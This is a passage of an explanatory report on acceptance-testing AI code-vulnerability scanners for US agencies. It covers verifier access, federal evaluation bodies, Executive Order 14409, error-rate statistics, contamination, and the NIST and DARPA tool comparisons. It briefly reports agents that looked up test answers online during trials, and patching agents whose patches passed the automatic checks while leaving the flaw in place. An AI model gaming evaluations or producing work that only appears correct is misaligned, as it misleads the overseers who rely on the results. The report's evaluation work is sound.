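### How far ordinary software testing goes

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, has taken a different view. Two of its officials, Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa, argued in November 2024 that AI testing is a subset of software testing. *CISA Says Software TEVV Can Be Used for AI System Evaluation* (Edwards, 2024) reports that they reject the idea that safety concerns, the need to test validity and reliability, or probabilistic behavior make AI different from other software. They also regard red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as one part of AI testing and not a replacement for the rest.

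Conventional software testing is a good model for organizing tests of AI products. Conventional software also controls brakes and medical pumps, and it can also behave differently on identical input, for example when two processes compete to finish first. Testers have decades of experience with written plans, fixed versions, defect records and regression tests. Two of the three faults that degraded Claude Code in spring 2026 were a changed default setting and a bug in the surrounding software, both familiar problems. An agency that discarded its existing test procedures because a product contained AI would lose a lot.

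The argument is weaker about what a passed test proves. If a tax program miscalculates refunds for people with negative income, a programmer can find the responsible line, correct it and see which other calculations use it. When a model overlooks a flaw in code, the programmer has no such line to correct. Changing the prompt may help the tool find that flaw but make it worse at finding another. Nobody can write a complete specification of what vulnerable code looks like either, so testers have no full list of requirements to check.

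The Department of Defense concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Spring and Bawa partly allow for this by calling for new tools and benchmarks at the "tactical level", and a large part of the department's guidebook is about such tools. A buyer can therefore use its ordinary test office, contract and records, as CISA suggests, but should not assume that an AI tool will perform in untested cases as it did in tested ones.

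### The access a verifier needs

A contractual right to test is of limited use until the parties agree on what the tester can reach. "Access" to a model can mean several things, as Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) points out. An agency might use the model through a service that the company controls, run a copy in a government environment, or receive it only for security testing. A verifier of a security tool needs at least the following:

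| Access | Purpose | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version | Every run tests the same product | The seller changes the model halfway through, and the score mixes two products |
| The configuration, including prompts, settings and filters | The test matches what the agency will use, and others can repeat it | The scanner passes with a longer reasoning time than customers get |
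| Repeated runs | The tester sees how much the answers vary | A lucky run passes |
| Logs of inputs, outputs, files opened and models called | The tester can find the cause of a failure | Nobody can tell whether the scanner misjudged a file or never opened it |
| The production endpoint, the network address that serves ordinary customers | The tester can compare the delivered product with the tested one | The seller's test server performs better than the service that customers use |

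A verifier should have access to both a fixed version of the tool and the production endpoint. It can run the full test on the fixed version, then send a smaller set of the same cases through an ordinary customer account, preferably without telling the seller which requests are tests. If the results for those cases differ by more than the tool's normal variation, the agency is probably not receiving the product the verifier tested.

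The seller usually produces the logs, so a log entry that names a model is only the seller's claim that this model answered. The agency can record what it sent and received, but this will not show what happened on the seller's servers. Running an open-weight model on government machines removes much of this difficulty, because the agency then holds the model and can keep it unchanged for as long as it likes. The agency may have to accept a weaker model in return.

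### Test offices, contractors and institutes

An agency's own test office is the natural first choice because it knows the agency's systems and the seller has no say over its budget. The Pentagon has the strongest tradition of in-house testing, and few civilian agencies have anything comparable. Each military service has its own testers, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, approves the test plans for major programs and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office cut from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The services can still run their tests, but fewer people outside the services now check the plans and conclusions.

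Contracted assessors could supply the missing skills. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These outside organizations work mainly for government sponsors, and their agreements restrict other work, so they don't rely on money from the companies whose models they would assess. The paper recommends them for government reviews of new models, but they could also test a security tool for an agency.

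Contractors would be independent of the seller but less independent of the buyer. A program office that has promised its leadership a new scanner by spring may not welcome a contractor's report that the scanner misses half the flaws. One remedy, based on NASA's arrangement, is to have the assessor report to someone other than the official in charge of the purchase.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has more experience with the newest models. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. It works under agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them.

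CAISI doesn't depend on developers for its budget, but it does depend on them for access, and it doesn't control what it publishes. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Budd, also raised the reported pause. Freedom to report findings is part of managerial independence. It also has practical value, because an agency doing market research can't use an evaluation it hasn't seen.

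The UK AI Security Institute is in a similar position. It is part of the British government's science and technology department, so the government pays its staff, and developers agree to give it early access to their models. It studies what advanced models can do, including how well they can hack, but it does not accept products on behalf of British departments.

### Capability tests and acceptance tests

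CAISI and the British institute mostly measure capability, meaning the most a model can do, whereas an acceptance test measures what one product will normally do for one buyer. Examiners can therefore interpret the same result completely differently depending on the type of test.

If a model produces a working attack in 3 of 100 attempts, a capability examiner should take this seriously, because an attacker may need only one success. But a scanner that found a given flaw in only 3 of 100 scans would be nearly useless to an agency. False alarms are also a bigger problem for the agency, because its programmers have to read each one, while an attacker loses only a little computing time.

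Capability examiners often test the base model with their own tools and instructions to find the limits of what it can do. The agency, however, will use the model inside a seller's product, with the seller's prompts and filters, on code that no national institute has seen. A high capability score is still useful in market research, since a scanner is unlikely to find flaws that its base model cannot recognize under any conditions, but it cannot replace the buyer's decision. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) defines the acquirer as the party that specifies the requirements and accepts the result.

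### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The federal government's largest new testing program tests only capability. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers the defense of government networks in its second section and sets up a review of advanced models in its third.

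Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

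Under the voluntary part of the program, a developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", which it can help choose. That limited release may come well before the public one. The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licensing or approval system.

Critics dispute how voluntary the framework is. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), points out that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the designation or contest a benchmark it is not allowed to see. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) relies more on that summer's events. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and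 Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad release. All of this happened before the voluntary framework was ready.

The White House said in August that it had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House briefed companies on August 4 but did not plan to publish the text and would give details only to participants. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, so the British institute's place in the arrangement is uncertain. Even much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which models were covered, according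 to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, declined to say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, according to Defense One. Little more became public during the fall. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know.

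VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6 in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He also reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. By early December, then, the government was reviewing models before release, but outsiders could not tell how many had gone through the 30-day arrangement or what score made a model "covered".

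An agency choosing a code scanner gains little from this program. Passing the threshold means a model is dangerous enough to deserve scrutiny, but it doesn't show how often the model raises false alarms or how well it performs on the agency's code. Many of the people who select the scanner won't have clearance to read the results. The White House also told developers in August that the program would exclude open-weight models, the ones an agency could most easily run and keep unchanged on its own machines.

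### The NSA as examiner and user

VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the leading models in tests. Developers do not pay for its work, but the agency also wants to use the models it examines. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba told an industry audience in August. According to *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026), the agency's talks with developers are also meant to speed up its own acquisition of AI. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to finish "much faster" some analytical tasks that now take days or weeks.

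The NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos by August. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency was using it to test the defenses of US military networks and studying how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

Using a model can make an agency better at examining it, because analysts who work with Mythos every day will notice failures that a two-week benchmark would miss. But it also creates conflicts of interest. An agency that relies on a supplier's model may hesitate to report a defect that would take the model out of service, or to anger a company whose next model it wants early. It may also judge a model by different standards than a civilian buyer would. An intelligence agency looking for one way into a foreign network can tolerate far more false leads than a tax agency repairing its own software. No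 public evidence shows that these conflicts have affected a decision, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if they had, because the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished.

Under the executive order, the official who designates covered models also heads an agency that uses them. NASA deals with this kind of conflict by placing its reviewers outside the projects they review. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that the research centers carry out the assessments and that cleared federal agencies keep the final decision.

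An extra assessor would take time, and the whole access period lasts at most 30 days. More people would also know how to measure a model's hacking skills, and therefore what those skills are. The Federation of American Scientists considers the added burden manageable because the centers already have secure facilities, technical staff and defense contracts. The centers' staff would still need the same models and logs, and enough of the 30 days to repeat the tests.

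## What a test can prove about error rates

A scanner's score on an acceptance test depends on the scanner itself, how common flaws are in the test code, how many flaws the examiners planted and how many times they ran the scanner. An agency has to separate these effects before it can set a sensible pass mark.

### Why most alarms can be false

A buyer needs to know a scanner's false-positive rate as well as its precision and recall. Written as fractions, the three are:

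- Precision = real flaws reported ÷ everything reported
- Recall = real flaws reported ÷ all flaws present
- False-positive rate = sound locations wrongly reported ÷ all sound locations

A location is whatever unit the examiners count, such as a function. Suppose an agency's software has 10,000 functions, of which 50 contain a flaw. A scanner with 80% recall reports 40 of the 50 flawed functions. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also reports 199 of the 9,950 sound functions. Programmers receive 239 reports, of which 40 are correct, so the precision is about 17%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the scanner would raise about 10 false alarms, and its precision would be about 80%.

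In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of locations that are flawed), *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate:

precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When flaws are rare, better recall hardly improves precision. A scanner that found all 50 flaws but kept the 2% false-positive rate would still have only 20% precision.

Intrusion detectors face much lower base rates. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from attacks. If a detector caught all 20 but also flagged one in every 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one in every 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected people to stop responding to them.

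Checking false alarms takes time. For *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues spent more than 150 hours inspecting 355 scanner reports by hand, or about 25 minutes on each. At that pace, the 239 reports would take about 100 hours, 83 of them spent on false alarms. The 50 reports at the lower false-positive rate contain the same 40 flaws and would take 21 hours. An agency's programmers might work faster, because Li and colleagues also classified the causes of the errors.

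A test overstates precision if flaws are more common in it than in real code. If examiners plant 100 flaws among 1,000 functions, the scanner with the 2% false-positive rate reports 80 real flaws and 18 false ones. Its precision is 82%, compared with 17% on the agency's own software. A test containing only flawed functions cannot measure false alarms. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) uses such a test and acknowledges that precision is perfect "by construction".

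A seeded test can still show which of two products would be more precise. *HALLMARK* (2026) makes this point about language models used to detect invented citations. If 2% of citations were invented, only 4% of GPT-5.1's warnings would be right, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini detects fewer invented citations but raises far fewer false alarms. This ranking is the same at any base rate because it depends only on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate.

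The false-positive rate depends on the unit counted. The 199 false alarms are 2% of the functions, but in a program of 500,000 lines they would be about 0.04% of the lines. A contract therefore has to name the unit or cap the number of false alarms per 10,000 functions.

### How many flaws a test needs

Suppose a seller promises that its scanner misses fewer than 1% of one kind of flaw, and the scanner finds all 50 that the examiners planted. That result is weak evidence for the seller's claim, because a scanner that missed exactly 1% would also find all 50 about 60% of the time.

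If a scanner misses a share *m* of flaws, and each flaw is an independent test, its chance of finding all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner misses less than 1% of flaws, examiners need a test that a scanner with a 1% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing. So 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, and *n* must be at least log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99, or 298.1. The examiners therefore need 299 flaws, and the scanner must find every one. As a shortcut, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who have not seen a certain complication in *n* operations take about 3 ÷ *n* as the upper limit on its rate.

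| Promise, at 95% confidence | Flaws needed if the scanner misses none | Flaws needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| Misses under 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Misses under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Misses under 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Misses under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Most agencies can't run the test in the bottom row, because someone has to write and check every seeded flaw. Good products can also fail a test that requires a perfect score. A scanner that misses one flaw in 500 has one-fifth of the promised 1% miss rate, yet it would fail the 299-flaw test about 45% of the time.

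Suppose a contract requires a scanner to find 65 of 100 seeded flaws. If it finds exactly 65, its recall on similar flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 74%. To show with 95% confidence that its recall is above 65%, the scanner would have to find 74 of the 100 flaws, or 142 of 200 (71%). A larger test therefore lets the agency set the pass mark closer to the recall it wants.

If examiners run the same test five times, the sample still contains only 100 flaws. Similarly, they learn little more from twenty versions of one programming mistake than from a single version.

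### What repeated runs add

If a tool has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw in one run, the chance that three independent runs all miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so at least one run finds it 94% of the time. False alarms accumulate in the same way. The figures below are for a false alarm with a 10% chance of appearing in each run.

| Which findings the agency keeps | Chance of keeping the real flaw | Chance of keeping the false alarm |
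|---|---|---|
| Those from a single run | 60% | 10% |
| Those in any of three runs | 94% | 27% |
| Those in at least two of three | 65% | 3% |
| Those in all three | 22% | 0.1% |

Keeping only the findings that appear in at least two of three runs gives slightly better recall and far fewer false alarms than a single run, but costs three times as much. *PBT-Bench* (2026), a test of bug-finding agents, uses this rule to decide which bugs an agent finds reliably.

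Actual tools show the same difference between real flaws and stray reports. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) gave ten small JavaScript programs to five configurations of Anthropic's Claude, five times each. They work for Snyk and used the findings of the rule-based scanner it sells as the answer key. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched the key, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, 80 appeared only once. These counts imply that pooling five runs raised the number of unmatched reports from about 71 in a single run to 161, but raised the number of matched ones by less than a fifth. Some of the unmatched reports were probably right. In one program, all 25 runs reported a database flaw that Snyk's scanner had apparently missed.

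Running a tool again helps only with flaws that it finds some of the time. An average recall of 60% could mean that the tool has a 60% chance of finding each flaw, or that it always finds the same 60% and never finds the rest. In the second case, another run adds nothing. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models on four WordPress plugins with known flaws, using five prompts and three rounds. In one plugin, no model found the known flaw in any of 90 attempts.

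A tool's overall score can also stay the same while its individual answers change. In the same experiment, Qwen 3.5 found the known flaws in 35% of attempts in each of the three rounds, but its result changed between rounds for about half of the combinations of plugin and prompt. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports running the same scan ten times on Pillow, a Python image library. The scanner gave 93.1% of 8,115 suspicious places the same verdict every time. Yet in one group of five vulnerabilities, a typical run reported only one, while the ten runs together reported four.

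An agency should therefore score a tool the way it will use it. If programmers will scan each release once, the relevant figure is the average for a single run. If they will combine the results of three runs, the examiners should do the same and count the false alarms from all three.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The list of known flaws in live software is too incomplete to measure recall. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that reports of severe bugs that had survived a decade or more in widely used code became several times more common in 2026. Years of earlier scans and reviews had evidently missed these bugs.

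An incomplete list of bugs also makes precision look lower than it is. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025, using the bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months as an answer key. Less than a tenth of the agents' findings matched the key, but a panel of AI judges rated 84% of the rest as real bugs. The panel's verdicts mostly agreed with a human grader's.

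Two tools can give a rough estimate of the total through a method called capture-recapture. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are marked. Software engineers have used the method for code and document inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

Suppose tool A finds 60 real flaws, tool B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. Tool B found half of A's flaws, so B's recall is probably about 50%. If its 50 flaws are half of the total, the software contains about 100:

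estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) ÷ shared flaws = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

Together the tools found 80 different flaws (60 + 50 − 30), which leaves about 20 undiscovered. Reviewers have to remove false alarms before they make this calculation, because a false alarm that both tools raised would count as a shared flaw.

The method assumes that the tools work independently, so that B is no more likely to find a flaw because A found it. But two products built on the same base model tend to find and miss the same flaws. If the software contains 100 flaws and the tools again find 60 and 50, but now share 45, the formula gives a total of only 67. The tools have found 65 different flaws, so the agency would conclude that two remain when the real number is 35. The estimate will be too high if one tool specializes in memory errors and the other in web forms, because they will share very few flaws.

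Tools built on models from different companies may still miss the same bugs. Paina and colleagues ran one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, nine times. Other models found a bug listed in the answer key 5% of the time when all nine runs had missed it, and 87% of the time when all nine had found it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Newer models may therefore be less independent of each other than older ones.

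Even with human inspectors, capture-recapture usually gives totals that are too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared its estimates with the known number of defects in eight inspected documents, and found no version accurate enough for practical use with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also attributes low estimates to assumptions that software projects don't fully meet. An agency that gets an estimate of 100 from two similar AI tools should read it as a likely minimum. Adding a rule-based scanner and a couple of human reviewers would make the estimate more credible.

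### Unrepresentative tests and leaked answers

A large test can still mislead if the flaws in its code are unlike those in the agency's code. Paina and colleagues used only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, languages that prevent most memory errors, so their results are weak evidence about old C code, where such errors are common.

The share of flaws a tool finds can also depend on how many each file contains. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), an older open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, found 91% of the flaws in C files that contained one flaw each, but only 39% in files that contained nine. In *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues report the same kind of steep drop on a set of 20,000 files. Newer models may do better, but an agency with neglected code should still put several flaws in some of its test files.

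Test-set contamination means that a tool has seen the answers, or something very close to them, before the test. The problem is older than language models. Axelsson doubted the low false-alarm rates in an early evaluation of intrusion detectors because the developers had received training data very similar to the test data.

Contamination is much more likely with language models because they are trained on public text that includes vulnerability databases and published repairs. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026), which tested models that assess vulnerabilities, reports that the models' training data extended past the publication dates of some test cases. An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. Neef and colleagues found agents doing this in preliminary trials and instructed them not to browse. Paina and colleagues cut off network access and removed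 the projects' revision history, which is safer than an instruction.

Contamination is hard to prove from scores alone. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), models tended to repair the same well-known vulnerabilities and mostly failed on artificial variants. The models may have memorized the published repairs, but the variants may also have been harder.

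Comparing results by date is a better check. A model that remembers published answers should do better on flaws that became public before its training data ended than on later ones. Paina and colleagues looked for such a difference and found none. They could not rule out memorization in three of their ten models because the developers had not published a cut-off date.

The safest test cases are new flaws in code that has never been public. Planting flaws in a famous open-source program is riskier, because a model may have memorized the original and detect the edit. Test cases also become less useful with age, because a replacement model usually has more recent training data, which may include flaws that were new to the old model. An agency that plans to retest therefore needs a reserve of flaws that it has never sent to a seller's server.

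### Figures for a solicitation

A solicitation for a code scanner could state the following figures. The agency would choose its own targets, but each pass mark has to fit the size of the test.

| Measure | Test material | Pass mark | What a pass supports, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 200 varied seeded flaws in private code like the agency's | At least 142 found | Recall above 65% |
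| Recall on the most dangerous kind of flaw | 59 seeded flaws of that kind | None missed | Misses under 5% |
| False alarms | 10,000 of the agency's own functions, with nothing planted | At most 12 false reports | False-positive rate under 0.2% |

People have to check every report from the third test, because code without planted flaws may still contain real ones. The solicitation could also set a standard for consistency. For example, it could require that at least 80% of the planted flaws a tool finds at least once in five runs be found in four or more of those runs.

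Before publishing these marks, the agency can calculate the workload they imply. If 50 of 10,000 functions are flawed, a scanner with 65% recall and a 0.2% false-positive rate would report about 33 real flaws and 20 false ones. Programmers would need about 22 hours to read these reports at 25 minutes each.

Bidders also need to know their chances of passing. A scanner with a true recall of 75% would pass the 200-flaw test about 92% of the time, but one with 70% would pass only about 41% of the time, even though it exceeds the agency's requirement. Allowing a second attempt with new flaws would be fairer to that scanner's seller, but it would also roughly double the chance that a scanner with a recall of exactly 65% passes, from about 4% to 8%.

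## What experiments with known flaws have found

Planted flaws are useful in an acceptance test only if tools find them about as often as they find real ones. NIST, the US standards agency, checked this by mixing planted and real flaws in one program, and the scanners it compared found the planted ones three times as often. Later experiments use more realistic flaws and far more capable tools, but buyers still have to judge how well a tool's score on other software predicts its performance on their own.

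### NIST's comparisons of code scanners

From 2008 to 2023, NIST held six Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATEs) for scanners that examine code without running it. NIST sent the same programs to several toolmakers, who ran their own products on them and returned the output. Its researchers then checked part of the output and published the results without product names.

The researchers wanted test code that was realistic, contained enough flaws for statistics and came with a full list of those flaws. No code they had met all three conditions, according to *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, so the fifth exposition used three kinds that each met two:

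| Test code | Realistic | Enough flaws | Full list of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large working programs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Programs with published vulnerabilities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small artificial programs | No | Yes | Yes |

The artificial programs came from Juliet, a test suite by the NSA. Its first version had about 60,000 cases covering 177 kinds of weakness. Each case contains a flaw and at least one safe way of doing the same thing. Merced writes in *Source Code Analysis Tool Evaluation* that the NSA avoided real code because it is difficult to decide whether a finding is correct and to identify the errors that tools missed.

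Eight scanners for C and C++ got very different results on the Juliet test suite. One looked for only 9% of the kinds of flaws in the suite and found 56% of the flaws of those kinds. Another looked for 42% of the kinds and found 25% of the flaws in them. The first scanner's seller could truthfully advertise more than twice the second scanner's recall, even though most buyers would find the second more useful.

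The scanners' recall was also generally higher on Juliet's cases than on published vulnerabilities in real programs, and their precision was higher than on large working programs. Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues report a similar difference in precision for Java scanners in *Evaluating Bug Finders*. Part of the reason is that real code is more complicated. On average, tools found about 20% of the flaws in the simplest artificial Java cases, but only 16% when the code included a loop or a condition.

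For the sixth exposition, NIST tried planting flaws in real programs. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, describe the results for an old version of Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. They located 49 real flaws in it and planted 26 more. Three of the 11 scanners found nothing. The other eight found an average of 29% of the planted flaws and 9% of the real ones. Five of them show how misleading the planted flaws could be:

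| Scanner | Planted flaws found (of 26) | Real flaws found (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| F | 11 | 1 |
| E | 9 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 9 |
| G | 8 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 8 |

A buyer who tested only with planted flaws would have chosen scanner F, which found one real flaw. Scanner C, which did best on real flaws, would have tied for fourth.

Delaitre and colleagues suspect that their planted flaws were simpler than real ones. The eight scanners found between 25% and 69% of the least complex flaws in Wireshark and almost none of the most complex. Planting can also produce flaws that are too hard to find or make no sense. Nine flaws in Wireshark pushed a memory address out of range in a way scanners could hardly recognize from the code. NIST used an automatic tool to plant 30 flaws in SQLite, a database program, but 26 of them depended on a value that no attacker could control.

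The scanners' findings overlapped very little in the large programs of the fifth exposition. In Wireshark, however, a scanner usually found more than 40% of the known flaws that another had found. The two results are not directly comparable because the Wireshark analysis counted only warnings about the 75 known flaws. An agency that wants to buy two scanners should therefore measure their overlap on its own code. Using both will raise recall if they find different real flaws, but if they mostly agree, the second scanner adds confidence and few new findings.

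NIST warns readers not to use its results to choose products. The toolmakers also ran these scans in 2018 and 2019, before the current generation of AI tools. The comparison is still good evidence about test design. Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues suggest that buyers test scanners with flaws they have already found in their own software. An agency could put 30 flaws that its programmers fixed in past years back into the code, alongside the newly planted ones. If a scanner does much better on the planted flaws, the agency should trust its lower score on the previously fixed ones.

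### The two DARPA challenges

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016. Fully automatic systems found, exploited and patched flaws in programs that contractors had written for the contest, on a simplified operating system. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a technical report by the winners of DARPA's later contest, describes the Challenge as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture. NIST gave scanners adapted versions of the Challenge programs for its sixth exposition, and the scanners that found any of the flaws found between 1% and 13% of them. A buyer can infer from the Challenge that machines could find, exploit and patch flaws without human help, but very little about how they would perform on ordinary software.

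The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source programs and gave teams access to large language models. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest analysis of the final in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Many of them belonged to the winning team and others organized the contest, but they had access to the competition database and the code of all seven systems. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects in C and Java, including Wireshark, the file-transfer program curl and software for medical images. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code.

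The organizers put 63 flaws of 34 types into these programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on old vulnerabilities, so that a language model could not rely on memorized answers. In 16 challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the program. In the other 32, the systems had to examine a recent change to the code, and eight of those changes contained no planted flaw.

| Submission | Points |
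|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a scanner's alert is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report that links these items for one flaw | Up to 7, or a loss of up to 7 if a link is wrong |

Points fell with time, so a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. The penalty for mistakes was surprisingly small. A team with half of its submissions wrong on a challenge lost only 6% of its points for that challenge, and one with 60% wrong lost 13%. An agency whose programmers have to read every submission would probably want a much harsher penalty.

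Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of those planted and 80% of those found), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. Some news reports, such as CyberScoop's, give lower figures for the final (77% found and 61% patched) because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63.

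These results combine several systems, but an agency would normally buy only one. Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, won with 393 points, and the security company Trail of Bits came second with 219. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in stability. One Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two leading systems. Another team lost most of its patching points because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches.

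Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the challenges to find out how hard they were. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java). They estimate that a system that only applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which team had the best AI, but it does suggest that an acceptance test should include the largest program the agency owns and run for days.

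Language models did make a difference. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Of the 22 different flaws in this group, 15 were in the challenges about recent changes, which gave the system a rough area to search. A buyer might reasonably expect more from a tool that checks each new change than from one that searches 20-year-old code.

Every scored program also came with harnesses, small pieces of code that feed inputs to the part under test. The organizers did not score five challenges that lacked them. Few government payroll systems have harnesses, so an agency would have to write them or have the tool do so before it could expect similar results.

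### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Software can automatically check that a patched program still compiles, no longer crashes on the input that used to crash it, and still passes the project's existing tests. Zhang and colleagues measured how much these checks miss. For each of the 63 flaws, they gave two patching agents an input that triggered it, and two experts read the patches that passed the checks.

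Claude Code passed the checks on 53 flaws, but its patches for 20 of them (38%) were wrong. A simpler agent passed the checks on 57, but its patches for 26 of them (46%) were wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how often an endless loop could repeat. One patch to an image library produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Another fixed a memory error but made part of an encoding routine unreachable. The projects' tests all passed because they did not cover these functions.

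The best systems in the final did better. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shellphish had no wrong patches, probably in part because its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and discarded doubtful patches. Two other teams got more than two-thirds of their patches wrong, mostly in bursts on one or two challenges.

These agents used models from 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but the weakness of the checks does not depend on the model. GitHub's checks on its own patching product have the same weakness. Lbath and colleagues report that an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases on a benchmark of real repairs. At that rate, an agency that had such a judge review 100 patches could expect a careful programmer to dispute about 15 of the verdicts.

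A buyer should therefore treat the share of patches that pass automatic checks as an upper limit on the share that are correct. A better acceptance test would have programmers read a random sample of the passing patches, including some from code that has few tests.

### Real flaws, costs and the released systems

In August 2025, DARPA announced that the teams had also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java and 6 in C. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws, according to CyberScoop. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in 10 projects, with patches for 12 of them. These findings are good evidence that the systems can handle real flaws as well as planted ones, but they don't show what share of all the real flaws the systems found.

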